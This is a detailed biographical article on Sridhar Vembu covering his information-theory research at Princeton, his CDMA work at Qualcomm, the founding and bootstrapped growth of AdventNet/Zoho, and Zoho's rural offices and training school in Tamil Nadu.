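# Sridhar Vembu's career, from IIT Madras and Princeton to chief scientist of Zoho

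## Training and research at IIT Madras, Princeton and Qualcomm

Sridhar Vembu, born in 1968, is an Indian engineer and businessman who co-founded Zoho Corporation, a privately held company that sells software as a service, which customers rent and use over the internet. Its products handle office documents, customer records and, under the name ManageEngine, corporate computer networks. Vembu received a bachelor's degree from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras in 1989 and a doctorate from Princeton in 1994, then worked at the wireless company Qualcomm for two years. In 1996 he started AdventNet with friends and brothers; the firm changed its name to Zoho Corporation in 2009. He became its chief executive in 2000. In 2021 the Indian government awarded him the Padma Shri, the country's fourth-highest civilian award, and appointed him to the National Security Advisory Board, a group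 of outside experts. In January 2025 he stepped down as chief executive, returning to technical work as chief scientist. The company had more than 17,500 employees by early 2026, according to *Dr. Sridhar Vembu*, a profile from IIITDM, an engineering institute he used to chair.

### From Chennai to Princeton

According to the IIITDM profile, Vembu grew up in a village in Thanjavur district, Tamil Nadu. But in *SridharKumudam*, the full text of an undated interview, he said he grew up in Chennai and spent summers and most school holidays in Umayalpuram, his mother's village. He was born there because his mother, following custom, went to her parents' house for the birth. Both parents came from farming families with six or seven acres, and his father had a job in the Chennai courts. Vembu attended one school in West Mambalam until the ninth standard and another in East Tambaram for the last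 three years, finishing in 1985. His schooling was in Tamil, and Bhagat (2013), in *Thanks to Rasheeda Bhagat for this nice article*, reported that he was the first from his school to get into IIT Madras. Vembu attributed his good marks to an excellent memory and a knack for examinations.

Vembu studied electrical engineering at IIT Madras and then at Princeton, which he entered on a scholarship in 1989. He told Bhagat that he avoided computer science at both places because it meant sitting in front of a computer, and he preferred building things. He planned to become a professor.

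His supervisor at Princeton was the information theorist Sergio Verdú, and his 1994 thesis was titled "Information Theory without Ergodicity Assumptions: Some New Results". In those years he also worked on a more practical problem, blind equalization. A radio or telephone link smears successive symbols into one another, and a receiver undoes this with an adjustable filter called an equalizer. A "blind" equalizer has to find the right settings without a known test signal. It usually does so by reducing some measure of error step by step, and it can get stuck in a bad setting. In *Convex cost functions in blind equalization*, Vembu, Verdú and colleagues (1994) replaced the usual error measures with convex ones, which have no false minima to get stuck in. They also anchored the filter so that it could not settle on the useless solution of producing no output.

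### Dropping the usual assumptions

Information theory sets limits on how far anyone can compress data and how fast they can send it over a noisy link. The limit on compression is entropy, the average unpredictability of a source in bits per symbol. It is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the symbol that turned up. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 11% of the time has an entropy of about 0.5, so a long record of its tosses can be compressed to about half its length. The limit on sending is the channel's capacity, the highest rate, in bits per use of the channel, at which the chance of a decoding error can go to zero as the blocks of data get longer.

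Textbook versions of these results usually assume that the source is stationary and ergodic. A source is stationary if its statistics do not change over time, and ergodic if one long run is enough to determine them. A source can be stationary without being ergodic. For example, if someone picks one of two different coins and then tosses only that coin for ever, the statistics do not change, but a single run, however long, gives the statistics of only one of the coins.

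The two assumptions matter because they allow a single number to describe the source. If a stationary and ergodic source has entropy H, nearly every long block of n symbols it produces has a probability close to 2^(−nH). The quantity (1/n) log 1/P(Vⁿ), where Vⁿ is the block produced, therefore converges to H as n grows. Without ergodicity it may converge to different values in different runs, and without stationarity it may not converge. To handle such sources, Verdú and the Japanese information theorist Te Sun Han had developed a method that keeps the whole probability distribution of this quantity, which they called the entropy spectrum, and a matching spectrum for the channel. Vembu's two best-known papers use this method.

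### When the separation theorem fails

Engineers normally build a communication system in two stages, one that compresses the data and one that protects it against noise. The separation theorem justifies this design. In its classical form, data can be sent reliably if the rate to which it can be compressed is below the channel's capacity, but not if that rate is above it. TU Berlin's *The Separation Theorem* calls the theorem the theoretical foundation of every modern communication standard, since it lets one team work on image and video compression and another on error-correcting codes, with plain bits passing between them.

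Shannon proved the theorem for stationary sources and channels without memory, and others extended it. *The Source-Channel Separation Theorem Revisited* (Vembu, Verdú and Steinberg, January 1995) gives a source and a channel for which it is false. The theorem's claim that data below capacity gets through is true for any source and channel, but its claim that nothing gets through above capacity fails for this pair. *Source-Channel Coding and Separation for Generalized Communication Systems* (Liang, Goldsmith and Effros, 2009) reports that the source crosses the channel with zero error even though its compressed rate is twice the capacity. The pair is also "information-stable", which roughly means that at each block length the spectra bunch around a single value, although that value can change with the length. Several of the earlier extensions had worked with exactly this class, so one cannot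 dismiss the counterexample as a pathology outside it.

A simpler example, not taken from the paper, illustrates how data can get through at twice the capacity. Suppose that a source needs 0.9 bits per symbol when the block length is even and 0.1 when it is odd, and that the channel carries 1 bit per use at even lengths and 0.2 at odd ones. The compression rate and the capacity must each hold for all long blocks, so the source's overall rate is 0.9 and the channel's capacity is 0.2. The classical theorem would therefore rule out sending this source over this channel. Yet every block gets through, because a block of 1,000 symbols needs 900 bits and the channel has room for 1,000, while a block of 1,001 symbols needs about 100 bits and the channel has room for about 200.

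If the channel instead carries 0.2 bits per symbol at even lengths and 1 at odd ones, the overall rate is still 0.9 and the capacity is still 0.2, but a block of 1,000 symbols needs 900 bits and the channel has room for only 200. The rate and capacity alone therefore can't show whether the channel can carry the source. That depends on whether the channel carries more bits at the block lengths where the source needs more.

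The illustration is a little unrealistic, because a real process cannot go from 900 bits of content to 100 by adding one symbol. The general theory permits this because it treats each block length separately and doesn't require a long block to begin like a short one. A continuous process can swing in the same way, but only slowly, over longer and longer stretches of time.

Vembu and his co-authors replaced the comparison of two numbers with a condition they called strict domination. Write Xⁿ for what goes into the channel, Yⁿ for what comes out, and W(Yⁿ|Xⁿ) for the probability that the channel turns one into the other. In the form given by Han (2018), in *Joint Source-Channel Coding Revisited*, a source can cross a channel reliably if there are some channel input, some sequence of thresholds cₙ and some sequence of small positive margins γₙ for which

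Pr{ (1/n) log 1/P(Vⁿ) ≥ cₙ } + Pr{ (1/n) log W(Yⁿ|Xⁿ)/P(Yⁿ) ≤ cₙ + γₙ } → 0 as n grows.

The margins must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that nγₙ still grows without limit. The probability on the left is the chance that the source produces a block too improbable to fit into cₙ bits per symbol. The probability on the right is the chance that the channel conveys too little information to carry cₙ bits per symbol plus the margin. If both go to zero, a two-stage design works, compressing the source at rate cₙ and then protecting the result with a channel code at the same rate. The total chance of error is at most the sum of the two probabilities plus a term that goes to zero as nγₙ grows.

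In the illustration, the source stays below and the channel stays above a threshold of 0.95 at even lengths and 0.15 at odd lengths. The only difference from the classical theorem is that the threshold can change with the length n, while the classical theorem needs one fixed number to separate source from channel at every length. The result therefore matters less for engineering practice than "the separation theorem fails" might suggest, because compression and protection can still be separate stages here. But, as Liang and colleagues pointed out, the two designers now have to exchange whole distributions, not a single rate.

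Some pairs that violate the sufficient condition might still work. Vembu and his co-authors also gave a weaker condition that every workable pair must meet. It lowers the channel's threshold by γₙ instead of raising it, and requires that, for any choice of thresholds, some channel input makes the *product* of the two probabilities go to zero. Han thought the sufficient condition simple and tight but found the necessary one some way from tight, and this mismatch prompted his paper. His version requires an input and one sequence of thresholds for which the *sum* goes to zero. This is at least as strong a requirement, because the sum goes to zero only when both probabilities do, while the product can go to zero when only one does.

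His proof that it implies the older condition is short. It starts with thresholds for which the sum vanishes and replaces them with arbitrary others. At block lengths where the new threshold is higher, the source is less likely to exceed it, and where it is lower, the channel is less likely to fall short of it. Either way one factor is tiny, so the product is too. Han did not settle whether his condition and the older one are equivalent. His necessary condition differs from the sufficient one only in the sign of γₙ, and γₙ vanishes in the limit, so the gap between them is very small.

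The classical theorem still holds where engineers mostly use it. In an earlier version of the paper, *An information-spectrum approach to joint source-channel coding*, Han showed that the theorem holds in full if either the source or the channel has the "strong converse" property. For a channel, this means that at any rate above capacity the chance of error approaches 1, rather than merely failing to approach 0. The channel in the illustration lacks this property, because a rate of 0.5 bits per use works at every even block length although the capacity is only 0.2. The 1995 paper also identified the channels that obey the classical theorem with every possible source as those whose capacity is the same whether a code must work at all long block lengths or only at infinitely many of them. The channel in the illustration has a capacity of 0.2 by the first standard and 1 by the second.

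Channels that do not behave like one steady average also matter to the wireless industry. Liang and colleagues studied a phone in slow fading, where the link's quality is random but stays fixed throughout a transmission. The link's capacity in the ordinary sense is that of its worst possible state, however unlikely. The researchers found that separate design remained optimal if the receiver could declare an outage in bad conditions, but not if the goal was the best average quality over all conditions.

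### Random bits from any source

In *Generating random bits from an arbitrary source*, published in September, Vembu and Verdú (1995) studied the rate at which fair coin flips can be extracted from a source of randomness, a problem that is the reverse of compression. They allowed the output to deviate from perfect fairness by an arbitrarily small amount and proved their results under three measures of that deviation. The source did not have to be stationary or ergodic.

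The answer depends on whether the number of output bits is fixed in advance. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a source is equally likely to be a fair coin or a biased coin with an entropy of 0.5 bits per toss, and that the same coin is used for all 1,000 tosses. If the output length may vary, one can count the heads to tell which coin it is. About 500 heads means the fair coin, and the tosses are already 1,000 fair bits. About 110 heads means the biased coin, and one can extract roughly 500 nearly fair bits from the tosses. The average output is 750 bits, or 0.75 bits per toss.

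With a fixed output length, the limit is 0.5. Suppose a procedure always outputs 750 bits. When the biased coin is in play, nearly all the probability falls on about 2^500 sequences of tosses. A fixed procedure turns each sequence into one output, so nearly half of the total probability falls on at most about 2^500 of the 2^750 possible outputs. If the bits were fair, those outputs would have only 2^(−250) of the probability. The least random case sets the limit because a procedure can merge sequences into one output but cannot split one sequence into several.

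In the general theorem, the fixed-length limit is the "inf-entropy rate", the bottom edge of the entropy spectrum. The variable-length limit is the lowest value to which the average entropy per symbol keeps returning as blocks grow, which here is 0.75. Vembu and Verdú were pleased by the symmetry with compression. Compressing this same source to a fixed length takes 1 bit per toss, because the code must allow for the most random case, the fair coin.

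Later researchers call the problem "intrinsic randomness" and have kept working on it. *Asymptotic Coupling and Its Applications in Information Theory* (2017) credits Vembu and Verdú with the fixed-length rate for a general source, and extends it to exactly fair bits with no loss of rate. *Variable-Length Intrinsic Randomness Allowing Positive Value of the Average Variational Distance* (2018) uses a different formulation of the variable-length problem, in which some error remains even in the limit, but names Vembu and Verdú's as the original. These citations show that the results were still in use more than twenty years later, though a few citations in a specialised literature do not show a large influence.

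Vembu had stopped believing in the work before it was published. In *SridharKumudam* he said that his doctoral research had come to feel meaningless, and quoted a Tamil proverb that a gourd on the page is no good for the curry. He compared himself, speaking to Bhagat, to a man who trains to be a bishop and starts to question God. He was 25, and he took a job in industry. The September 1995 paper lists his address as Qualcomm in San Diego.

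### Qualcomm and the problem of loud neighbours

Qualcomm was then trying to establish code-division multiple access (CDMA), a new way of running mobile networks that lets many users share the same radio frequencies at the same time. Each phone multiplies its data by its own rapid code, which spreads the signal over a much wider band than it needs. The receiver applies the same code to recover the signal, while other users' transmissions stay spread out as background noise. According to lecture slides from the University of Pittsburgh, Qualcomm proposed CDMA in 1990 and claimed it would increase capacity twentyfold or more. The slides describe the ensuing quarrel with supporters of the rival time-sharing method as having religious tones. The industry completed IS-95, a standard based on Qualcomm's design, in 1993, and commercial service began in 1996. Vembu worked at Qualcomm between these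 two events, from 1994 to April 1996.

He told Mitra (2007), in *Happily Bootstrapping*, that he had worked there on CDMA, power control and "some very detailed issues" in wireless communications. Power control is essential to CDMA because each user's signal interferes with every other. If twenty phones reach a base station with equal strength, each signal faces interference nineteen times its own power. At the basic IS-95 voice rate, recombining the spread signal boosts it by a factor of 128, which leaves it nearly seven times as strong as the interference. But if one phone arrives a hundred times stronger than the rest, the other nineteen each face interference 118 times their own power, and even after the boost they are barely stronger than it. Differences this large arise easily, since a phone that is ten times closer may arrive thousands of times stronger. The network therefore has to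 keep sending phones commands to raise or lower their power, which IS-95 does 800 times a second.

IIT Madras' *Dr. Sridhar Vembu*, a citation for its distinguished alumnus award, describes him as a systems design engineer who focused on CDMA for satellite communications. Satellites make power control harder because of the delay. With a satellite 1,400 km up, a signal takes at least nine milliseconds to travel from the phone to the satellite and down to a ground station, and the correction takes as long to return. During that round trip, a phone on an ordinary network would have received about fifteen commands. Engineers must therefore predict changes in the link or leave a safety margin that uses up capacity.

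One paper survives from this work. *Two different philosophies in CDMA* (Vembu and Viterbi, 1996) addressed a criticism of IS-95. Many engineers believed that a network could serve far more users if the receiver cancelled the interference between them, which IS-95 did not do. Vembu and Viterbi studied linear cancellers, the simpler kind, which do not need accurate knowledge of the strength and phase of each unwanted signal. Such a receiver treats the users' codes as different directions in a mathematical space and filters out every direction but the wanted one. IS-95 lets the interference in and relies on error-correcting codes to correct the resulting errors. The paper compared the two approaches on the link from phone to base station by the number of users each could serve per unit of bandwidth and area, and by robustness and fairness.

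His co-author, Andrew Viterbi, had co-founded Qualcomm and was its chief technical officer until 1996, according to the Online Archive of California's *Finding Aid for the Andrew J. and Erna Viterbi Family Archives, 1905-2007*. Viterbi was much more senior than Vembu, who was two years out of graduate school. Vembu does not appear to be named on any patent from the period. Gilhousen, Padovani and Wheatley had earlier patented a method for controlling the transmit power of mobile telephones at Qualcomm, so Vembu was refining a technique that the company already had.

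Vembu had twice avoided computer science, but he told Bhagat that the job changed his mind about software. His team built and tested its satellite system almost entirely in simulation before any hardware existed, and he concluded that software was "the real essence of everything".

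## How AdventNet was started, financed and turned into Zoho

AdventNet's first product was a software library for companies that make network equipment. A firm that sells routers, modems or office printers has to give its customers a way to check on the machines remotely, usually through the Simple Network Management Protocol (SNMP). Each machine runs a small program that keeps a numbered list of facts about it, such as how many data packets a port has dropped. A central program requests an item by its number, and the machine returns the value. The central program can also change some settings, and a machine can send an alert when something fails. The library, AdventNet's SNMP API, provided ready-made Java code for all this, so equipment makers didn't have to write their own. A second product, WebNMS, was a larger kit for building a whole management system.

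Tony Thomas, an engineer who had worked on network management at AT&T's Bell Labs, wrote the first version mostly alone. He expected to sell to companies like AT&T, but a firm of two or three people had no way to reach AT&T, Vembu told Warner (2010) in *“The Smartest Unknown Indian Entrepreneur” Talks About How He Built Zoho*. The buyers were instead Java programmers at equipment makers, who found the library in online newsgroups and directories, tried it, and then asked the price of a licence, which was usually $5,000 or $10,000. Vembu did the selling because he was the only one of the group in Silicon Valley, and he had little idea what to charge. One customer told him after signing that he would have paid ten times as much.

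The market was small because few companies make network equipment. Vembu told Sabharwal, in *The Man Behind the Largest Software Product Company in India* (2021), that the world market for the first product was probably worth $10 million a year. AdventNet's bigger rivals included Hewlett-Packard, which sold similar software. AdventNet had an advantage with the Japanese printer makers Kyocera and Konica Minolta because they competed with Hewlett-Packard and preferred to buy from someone else, according to Founding Fuel's *The Contrarian* (2022).

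### Two ventures that became one

Accounts of the founding differ, largely because AdventNet grew out of two separate efforts. One began in Chennai. Vembu's younger brother Kumar, also an engineer at Qualcomm, decided in October 1995 to go home and start a company. Another younger brother, Sekar, gave up a doctorate at Rochester to join him. They called it Vembu Systems and ran it from their father's house with two computers, according to a Times of India article reposted as *After 3-4 months, I had nothing to show for my sales effort* (2011). Sekar brought in Shailesh Kumar Davey, a friend from IIT Madras. Bhagat dates the start of this effort to 1994.

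The other effort began in New Jersey. AT&T was splitting up and paying staff to leave, and Thomas accepted the offer and wrote code at home. He had been three years ahead of Vembu at IIT Madras, and the two had met again while Vembu was at Princeton. The New Jersey company was at first in Thomas's name, and the partners reorganised it a couple of years later.

Vembu eventually connected the two efforts. After leaving Qualcomm in April 1996, he drove to Silicon Valley to find customers for his brothers, but found none. His savings of $20,000 lasted about five months, Bhagat reported, and he then took contract work as a programmer. Some months later, Thomas asked for help selling his software. Vembu put him in touch with Kumar, whose engineers in Chennai began to extend the software, and printed himself a card as vice-president for marketing. Based on these intervals, he probably started at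 AdventNet around the turn of 1997. Zoho's 2021 anniversary statement gives 1996 as the year of incorporation, so the company may have been incorporated before he joined. His joining later would also explain why Sabharwal says he moved to the United States in 1997 to build up sales, when he had lived there since 1989.

Sources also differ on who the founders were. The encyclopedia entry *Zoho Corporation* names only Vembu and Thomas, while Founding Fuel lists six: those two, Kumar and Sekar Vembu, Davey, and Srinivas Kanumuru. The longer list seems fairer, since all six had an equal say in the first few years. Thomas was the first chief executive, but he thought Vembu was the better businessman and insisted on passing him the title. After some hesitation, Vembu took it in 2000.

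### Living on sales

The founders started with Thomas's severance money, a little from family and friends, and the salary of Vembu's wife, also an engineer. They took contract work to pay bills, drove long distances to trade fairs and slept in cheap motels. The first orders were for about $2,000. In 1998 sales reached $300,000, according to Bhagat, and the founders could finally pay themselves. Sales were $1 million in 1999, then $3 million, then $10 million. If those figures are a year apart, AdventNet reached $10 million in 2001, but Vembu told Mitra that it had done so by 2000, when it had 115 engineers in India and seven people in the United States.

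In 1999 a technology company offered $25 million for AdventNet, 25 times that year's sales by Bhagat's figure. Vembu asked his co-founders whether they would regret refusing if AdventNet was worth nothing in five years. All of them said no, Founding Fuel reported. A manager at one would-be buyer, possibly the same company, told Vembu he was making a mistake. Vembu persuaded him to join AdventNet, where he built up the sales team. By 2010 he was a vice-president, and his former employer no longer existed.

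A venture capital investor offered to fund AdventNet around 2001. Vembu told Banerjee, in *Money Always Comes With Strings Attached* (2016), that the draft agreement required AdventNet to guarantee the investor an "exit or liquidity" within seven to eight years. The investor called this a standard clause. Venture funds usually have to return their backers' money after about ten years, so they need each company to find a buyer or list on a stock exchange before then. Vembu did not think he could promise an exit, and he said it was the last time he considered outside money.

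The clause would have come due around 2008 or 2009, during the financial crisis and while most of the company's online products were still free or new. AdventNet would have had to sell itself at a bad price or concentrate on whatever looked best to a buyer. Vembu also objected that venture capitalists push founders to be ambitious too early, and he told Warner he disliked Wall Street's culture and the pressure of quarterly targets. He argued, too, that software needs little capital. This was true of AdventNet, which already had paying customers and did nearly all its development in Chennai, but a company with no product to sell and engineers in California would have found it harder to follow his example.

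### The collapse of 2001 and ManageEngine

AdventNet's customers were mostly start-ups, and nearly all of these failed in the telecom crash. Vembu described the same collapse in three interviews but gave different numbers. He told Mitra there were about 100 start-ups, told Banerjee that three of more than 150 customers survived, and told Warner that one or two of 200 or 300 start-ups were still alive, not counting big companies like Cisco.

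Revenue still grew in 2001, because of software already in use, then fell in 2002, by about 30% over a year. Vembu reckoned that it would have fallen 70% if Chinese and Japanese demand had not picked up. That would have left about $3 million a year for some 120 people, or $25,000 each for wages, rent and everything else. It helped that AdventNet had been frugal and had not gone on a hiring spree during the boom, but on Vembu's estimate, the company might well have failed without its Asian customers.

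AdventNet roughly broke even, with perhaps one quarter of losses. Vembu told Mitra that "we did not want to let anybody go", but he told Warner that he had dismissed salespeople because they had nobody to sell to. The engineers stayed but had little to do. The founders disagreed about what to do next. Kumar, for example, wanted to concentrate on India, while Vembu wanted to sell to the world first. Between 2002 and 2004 four of the six left to run companies of their own, and only Davey remained with Vembu. Vembu remembered these years as depressing, and at times he thought of selling the company. Thomas, at least, does not seem to have left on bitter terms. He later came back and now leads Zoho's business in the United States.

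The idle engineers went to work on two new product lines. The first, ManageEngine, came out in 2003 and used the company's existing technology. AdventNet had been selling parts to makers of network equipment, who built them into their own products. ManageEngine was a finished product for the far more numerous companies that used the equipment. Hewlett-Packard and Computer Associates sold similar tools to very large organisations, so AdventNet aimed at medium-sized ones.

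In the 1990s, AdventNet would have needed a large sales force to reach thousands of medium-sized companies. By 2004, a computer manager with a problem was likely to search for it on Google, and AdventNet could buy an advertisement next to the results. Vembu told Mitra that by 2007 the company was gaining thousands of customers a month, most of them over the internet, and that resellers brought in perhaps half of sales. By then, ManageEngine supplied 70% of revenue and equipment makers the other 30%.

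### Online software for a fifth of the price

AdventNet started its second product line after becoming a customer of Salesforce, the leading seller of online customer-relationship management (CRM) software, which keeps track of a company's contacts and sales. Vembu was paying $65 a month per user and thought he could make something better for less. His engineers first wrote a CRM program for customers to install on their own computers, then decided that the market was moving online and rewrote it. Meanwhile, another team built an online word processor in three or four months, and it came out first. Vembu dates the start of Zoho.com to 2005. The office suite followed in 2006, the year Google entered the same market.

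Zoho charged $12 a month for each CRM user, and the first three were free. A sales team of ten would pay $84 a month, compared with $650 at Salesforce. Zoho's fee came to about $1,000 a year, which was too little to pay for a salesperson's visits. Zoho could therefore serve small firms profitably only if they found the product themselves, tried the free version and signed up without help. Vembu told Mitra, "We are going to compete on price." He said that Salesforce spent 75% of its revenue on winning customers, and asked why he should not give the software away instead.

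If his figure is right, Salesforce had about $16 of each $65 left for everything else, including profit, and most of the price difference would come from doing without a sales force rather than from cheaper engineers. But the 75% is a competitor's estimate and may be too high. If the true share was half, Salesforce had about $32 left, and Zoho's lower costs in India would have to explain much more of the gap.

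AdventNet's costs were low. In 2007 it had 600 engineers in India and eight people in Silicon Valley. It recruited from colleges that other employers ignored, and trained some school-leavers itself. Its American office was in Pleasanton, where the rent was less than half what it would have paid in Silicon Valley. In a 2008 column republished by Rediff, Mitra put AdventNet's revenue at $40 million a year and its profit at $1 million a month. On those figures, it spent about $28 million a year, or $46,000 per employee, on pay, offices, servers, advertising and everything else.

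AdventNet's older products funded Zoho. In 2007 Zoho's CRM had 50,000 users at about 3,000 businesses, most of them on the free version, and 300,000 people had signed up for the office suite, which earned no revenue. When Mitra asked whether he would raise capital for Zoho, Vembu said "Absolutely not", because ManageEngine and the equipment makers generated enough cash. He also turned down an offer from Salesforce to buy Zoho.

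In 2009 AdventNet renamed itself Zoho Corporation after its newest product line, though that line was not its most profitable. ManageEngine was still the biggest earner in 2011, with more than 40,000 customers. By 2021 Zoho One, a bundle of the company's business applications, earned the most, followed closely by the CRM products. By then, 90% of revenue came from outside India.

### The price of independence

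"With external money, you can get to the market fast", Vembu told Founding Fuel, but then fast growth becomes mandatory. He said that staying private "imposes a cost, which we are happy to pay". For example, Zoho held back Zoho Creator, a tool for building simple applications, by a year to eighteen months so that it could release it online, although customers were asking for a version to install. The delay gave competitors another year, and Vembu cited it as an example of a decision that a public company would find hard to make.

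Vembu admitted to Mitra in 2007 that he could not persuade large companies to adopt the office suite. He hoped their employees would take it up one at a time, which is cheap for the seller but slow. He paid his own employees bonuses instead of offering stock options, which he considered meaningless in a company he did not intend to sell.

Freshworks, which a former Zoho employee founded in 2010, gives some idea of how much faster Zoho might have grown with outside money. It sold similar software, took venture capital and listed in New York in 2021. That year, its eleventh, its revenue was $371 million, about nine times AdventNet's at the same age. The market for online software was far larger by then, so outside money cannot explain the whole difference. Freshworks also made an operating loss of $205 million that year. Zoho had revenue of $677 million in the financial year 2021, and its profit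 before interest, tax and depreciation was half of that. Salesforce, which Zoho had set out to undercut, had revenue of $21 billion, about thirty times Zoho's.

Zoho's revenue grew from $40 million in 2008 to about $1.5 billion in the year to March 2025, an average increase of about 24% a year.

### Size and ownership

Zoho used to refuse to publish its results, but Indian law requires it to file accounts. These show revenue of ₹12,313 crore in the year to March 2025 (a crore is ten million), up 17.8% from the previous year, according to Digital Terminal's *Zoho Hits Historic ₹12000 Crore Revenue Milestone in FY25*. Motilal Oswal's *Zoho's FY25 revenue tops Rs 12,000 crore* (2026) reported that net profit slipped from ₹3,299 crore to ₹3,191 crore, or about $380 million. Expenses rose by 30.5%, mainly because of spending on infrastructure. Profit fell from about 32% of revenue to 26%, still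 a high margin.

The only figures for 2025 come from Zoho itself, which announced that revenue had grown by 20% and the number of customers by 32%, to more than a million organisations (Zoho, 2026). Average revenue per customer must therefore have fallen by about 9%, as one would expect if most of the new customers were small or had only just started paying.

Zoho had more than 17,500 or more than 19,000 employees in 2026, depending on the source. In October 2026 the company cancelled that year's pay rises and cut its marketing budget. Vembu blamed a fourfold rise in server prices, the cost of using AI and an uncertain outlook for software, according to Business Standard's *Zoho pauses annual pay hikes, cuts marketing spend amid rising AI costs* (2026). Zoho runs its own servers instead of renting capacity from Amazon or Microsoft. Vembu had long presented this as a saving, saying that public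 software companies spend 20–22% of revenue on renting capacity, but it also means Zoho pays directly for jumps in hardware prices. Kanchwala reported in *Zoho Skips 2026 Salary Hikes As AI Costs Surge* that the company had not increased its headcount for 18 months and that Vembu said it would try to avoid mass layoffs.

Vembu appears to own little of the company. According to the encyclopedia entry *Zoho Corporation*, his sister Radha, who runs the company's email product, owned 47.8% as of 2023, Sekar 35.2%, Thomas 8% and Vembu 5%. This is weaker evidence than a company filing, and the holdings may have changed since. The figures also fit poorly with press descriptions of Vembu as a billionaire. A 5% stake would be worth $1 billion only if Zoho were worth $20 billion, about thirty times its 2021 revenue, so the press may be counting his family's shares as his. If the figures are right,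 Vembu could not have kept Zoho private by his own vote, although he and Radha together held 52.8%, a majority.

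## Moving software development to rural Tamil Nadu

AdventNet started training school-leavers in 2005, six years before it opened its first rural office. Its managers had noticed that engineers with terrible college marks often did very well at work. When they polled the staff in 2004, only 20% said college had been really useful for their job, while 56% called it a waste of time, according to Zoho Schools, the company's training programme. The other 24% said college was good but they had fooled around.

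### Hiring without degrees

Zoho Schools, originally called Zoho University, began with two teachers and five or six students. Zoho dates it to 2005, while The Weekend Leader's *He Traded a Life in Silicon Valley for Villages* (2025) gives 2004–05. Applicants must be 17 to 20 years old and cannot have a degree. Those who want to be programmers take a test of mathematical word problems in English and Tamil, which requires no programming knowledge. Interviewers don't ask for certificates, according to Zoho Schools' *Frequently Asked Questions*.

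The course lasts two years. In the first year, trainee programmers study programming languages, mathematics and communication. They watch lessons at their own pace and spend class time on projects, without exams or grades. In the second year, they work as interns in Zoho's product teams. Zoho charges no fees and pays students ₹10,000 a month, a little over $100, and up to ₹20,000 during the internship. Those who finish start on ₹6–9 lakh a year (a lakh is 100,000), at least as much as Zoho typically pays a new college graduate. No contract requires them to stay.

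Founding Fuel reported in 2022 that more than 13,000 people had applied for 125 places, so Zoho accepted about 1%. Most of the training still takes place in Chennai, where the campus had around 200 students in April 2025. The campus in Tenkasi, the rural district where Zoho has its largest village office, had 80.

Zoho often says 15% of its employees came through the schools. But CIOL's *Where Opportunity Meets Potential*, a company announcement from that year, puts the share at "more than 10%", with just over 2,000 graduates to date. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because 2,000 graduates would make up about 11% of the company's 17,500 employees even if none had ever left. The 15% may describe recruitment instead, since Zoho Schools also says it supplies 15% of the people the company needs each year.

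The students finish with a job but no degree, and Zoho Schools advises them not to study for one at the same time. How much they give up depends on what they would have done otherwise. The best evidence on this is *Socio-Economic Impact Measurement (SEIM) of Operations at Tenkasi*, a 2021 study by a consulting firm that Zoho hired. The firm interviewed 139 employees in Tenkasi, about a third of whom had come through the schools. Of those graduates, 47% said they would otherwise have gone to college, and 45% had planned to get a job.

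### From a shed to a network of offices

Zoho opened its first rural office in 2011, with six employees in a thatched shed in Mathalamparai, a village in Tenkasi district about 650 km from Chennai. Praval Singh, a Zoho vice-president, told Surender (2023) that the idea came from realising that most employees had grown up in smaller towns and villages outside Chennai. The team built Zoho Desk, which companies use to handle customers' questions and complaints, and launched it in 2016.

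The office grew more slowly than Zoho had planned. It had about 300 employees when The News Minute's *How rural youth in TN's Tenkasi are turning software developers* reported a target of 1,000 by the end of 2019. It had 436 in 2020 and just over 700 in December 2023, still short of the target four years after the deadline. By October 2025 it had 1,200, according to The Week, although some articles from that year still gave an old figure of 500.

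Zoho also opened an office in Renigunta, in the neighbouring state of Andhra Pradesh. Forbes India (2020) reported that the two offices together had 500 of the company's 9,300 employees in mid-2020.

Because of the pandemic, Vembu asked all his staff in March 2020 to go back to their home towns, and Zoho then rented houses and halls near them as small offices. By April 2021 it had about 20 of these offices, mostly in India, and planned 100 more, according to Zoho's *Rise in overall income, employment and education, and community development* (2021). But many had only five or six people, and sometimes just one or two turned up. Offices this small could not offer the free food and transport that larger ones did, and employees missed learning from experienced colleagues.

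Zoho linked the small offices to bigger ones in cities such as Madurai and Coimbatore, where staff from the small offices would spend a few days each fortnight or month. Zoho (2023) described "hubs" for 1,000 or more people and "spokes" for up to 100. It had five hubs, including Chennai, and about 30 spokes.

### Running the company from a village

Vembu moved from California to Tenkasi in October 2019 and settled in Mathalamparai. He told Forbes India that he wanted to set up village offices of 10 to 20 people, and decided that he would have to live in a village himself to do this. He hoped that well-paid employees from the city would coach local young people, whom Zoho could then hire, though he expected the city employees to bring bad habits as well as good ones.

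He started work at 4 a.m., mid-afternoon in California, with calls to the American offices. At six he went for a long walk, and he sometimes swam in the village well. Before the pandemic he had held open question sessions with employees under a banyan tree on the Chennai campus. These moved to Zoho's own video-conferencing software. Zoho's managers already had a lot of autonomy, which must have made it easier to run the company from 650 km away. He ran it from there for a little over five years, until he stepped down as chief executive.

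He also founded a free school in a nearby village, where 130 pupils were enrolled in 2023. Zoho ran a 110-acre farm in the district and employed its 55 labourers all year, which is unusual for farm work. It paid men ₹350 a day and women ₹200. A woman working 26 days a month would have earned ₹5,200, about half of what Zoho paid its students.

### The argument for rural jobs

Vembu argues that talented people are as common in villages as in cities, but they leave because the good jobs are elsewhere, and the villages decline. Since programmers can work anywhere with a fast internet connection, he says, a company can bring the jobs to the people, and the salaries it pays will support other local businesses.

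Vembu told The Week in 2021 that almost anywhere in India at least half a million people live within 30 km. This is a good reason to think that a company needing a few hundred programmers can find them in a rural district, even if talent is unevenly spread, particularly if it trains them itself. But Zoho has also relied on people from elsewhere. About 40% of the employees in the 2021 study came from Tenkasi or neighbouring Tirunelveli. In 2023 Zoho had nearly 2,000 people in villages and smaller towns and had hired about half of them locally.

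His claim about migration is harder to accept. He compares losing talented people to the erosion of topsoil. In April 2026 he wrote that villages in Thanjavur district, where his family comes from, had lost a lot of talent in 40 years and that "It is time to go back", according to Business Today's *'It’s time to go back...'* (2026). In Open Magazine's *India’s first software product unicorn taps into underprivileged youth*, he also argued that the typical migrant spends an entire working life in debt, first for college and then for a house and a car.

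But migrants usually leave because they can earn more. Sato (2011), on migration in south India, noted that people who leave farming can raise their incomes substantially, though farm wages had surged too. Migrants also send money home. The consultants in Tenkasi talked to 19 graduates of the local Zoho school who had been posted elsewhere, nearly all of whom had worked in Chennai. Eighteen were supporting family or friends, compared with 67% of the employees who worked in Tenkasi. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a village can lose some of its most able young people and still gain income from them. Vembu's argument is strongest on the other losses, which are the teaching, advice and new businesses they might have provided.

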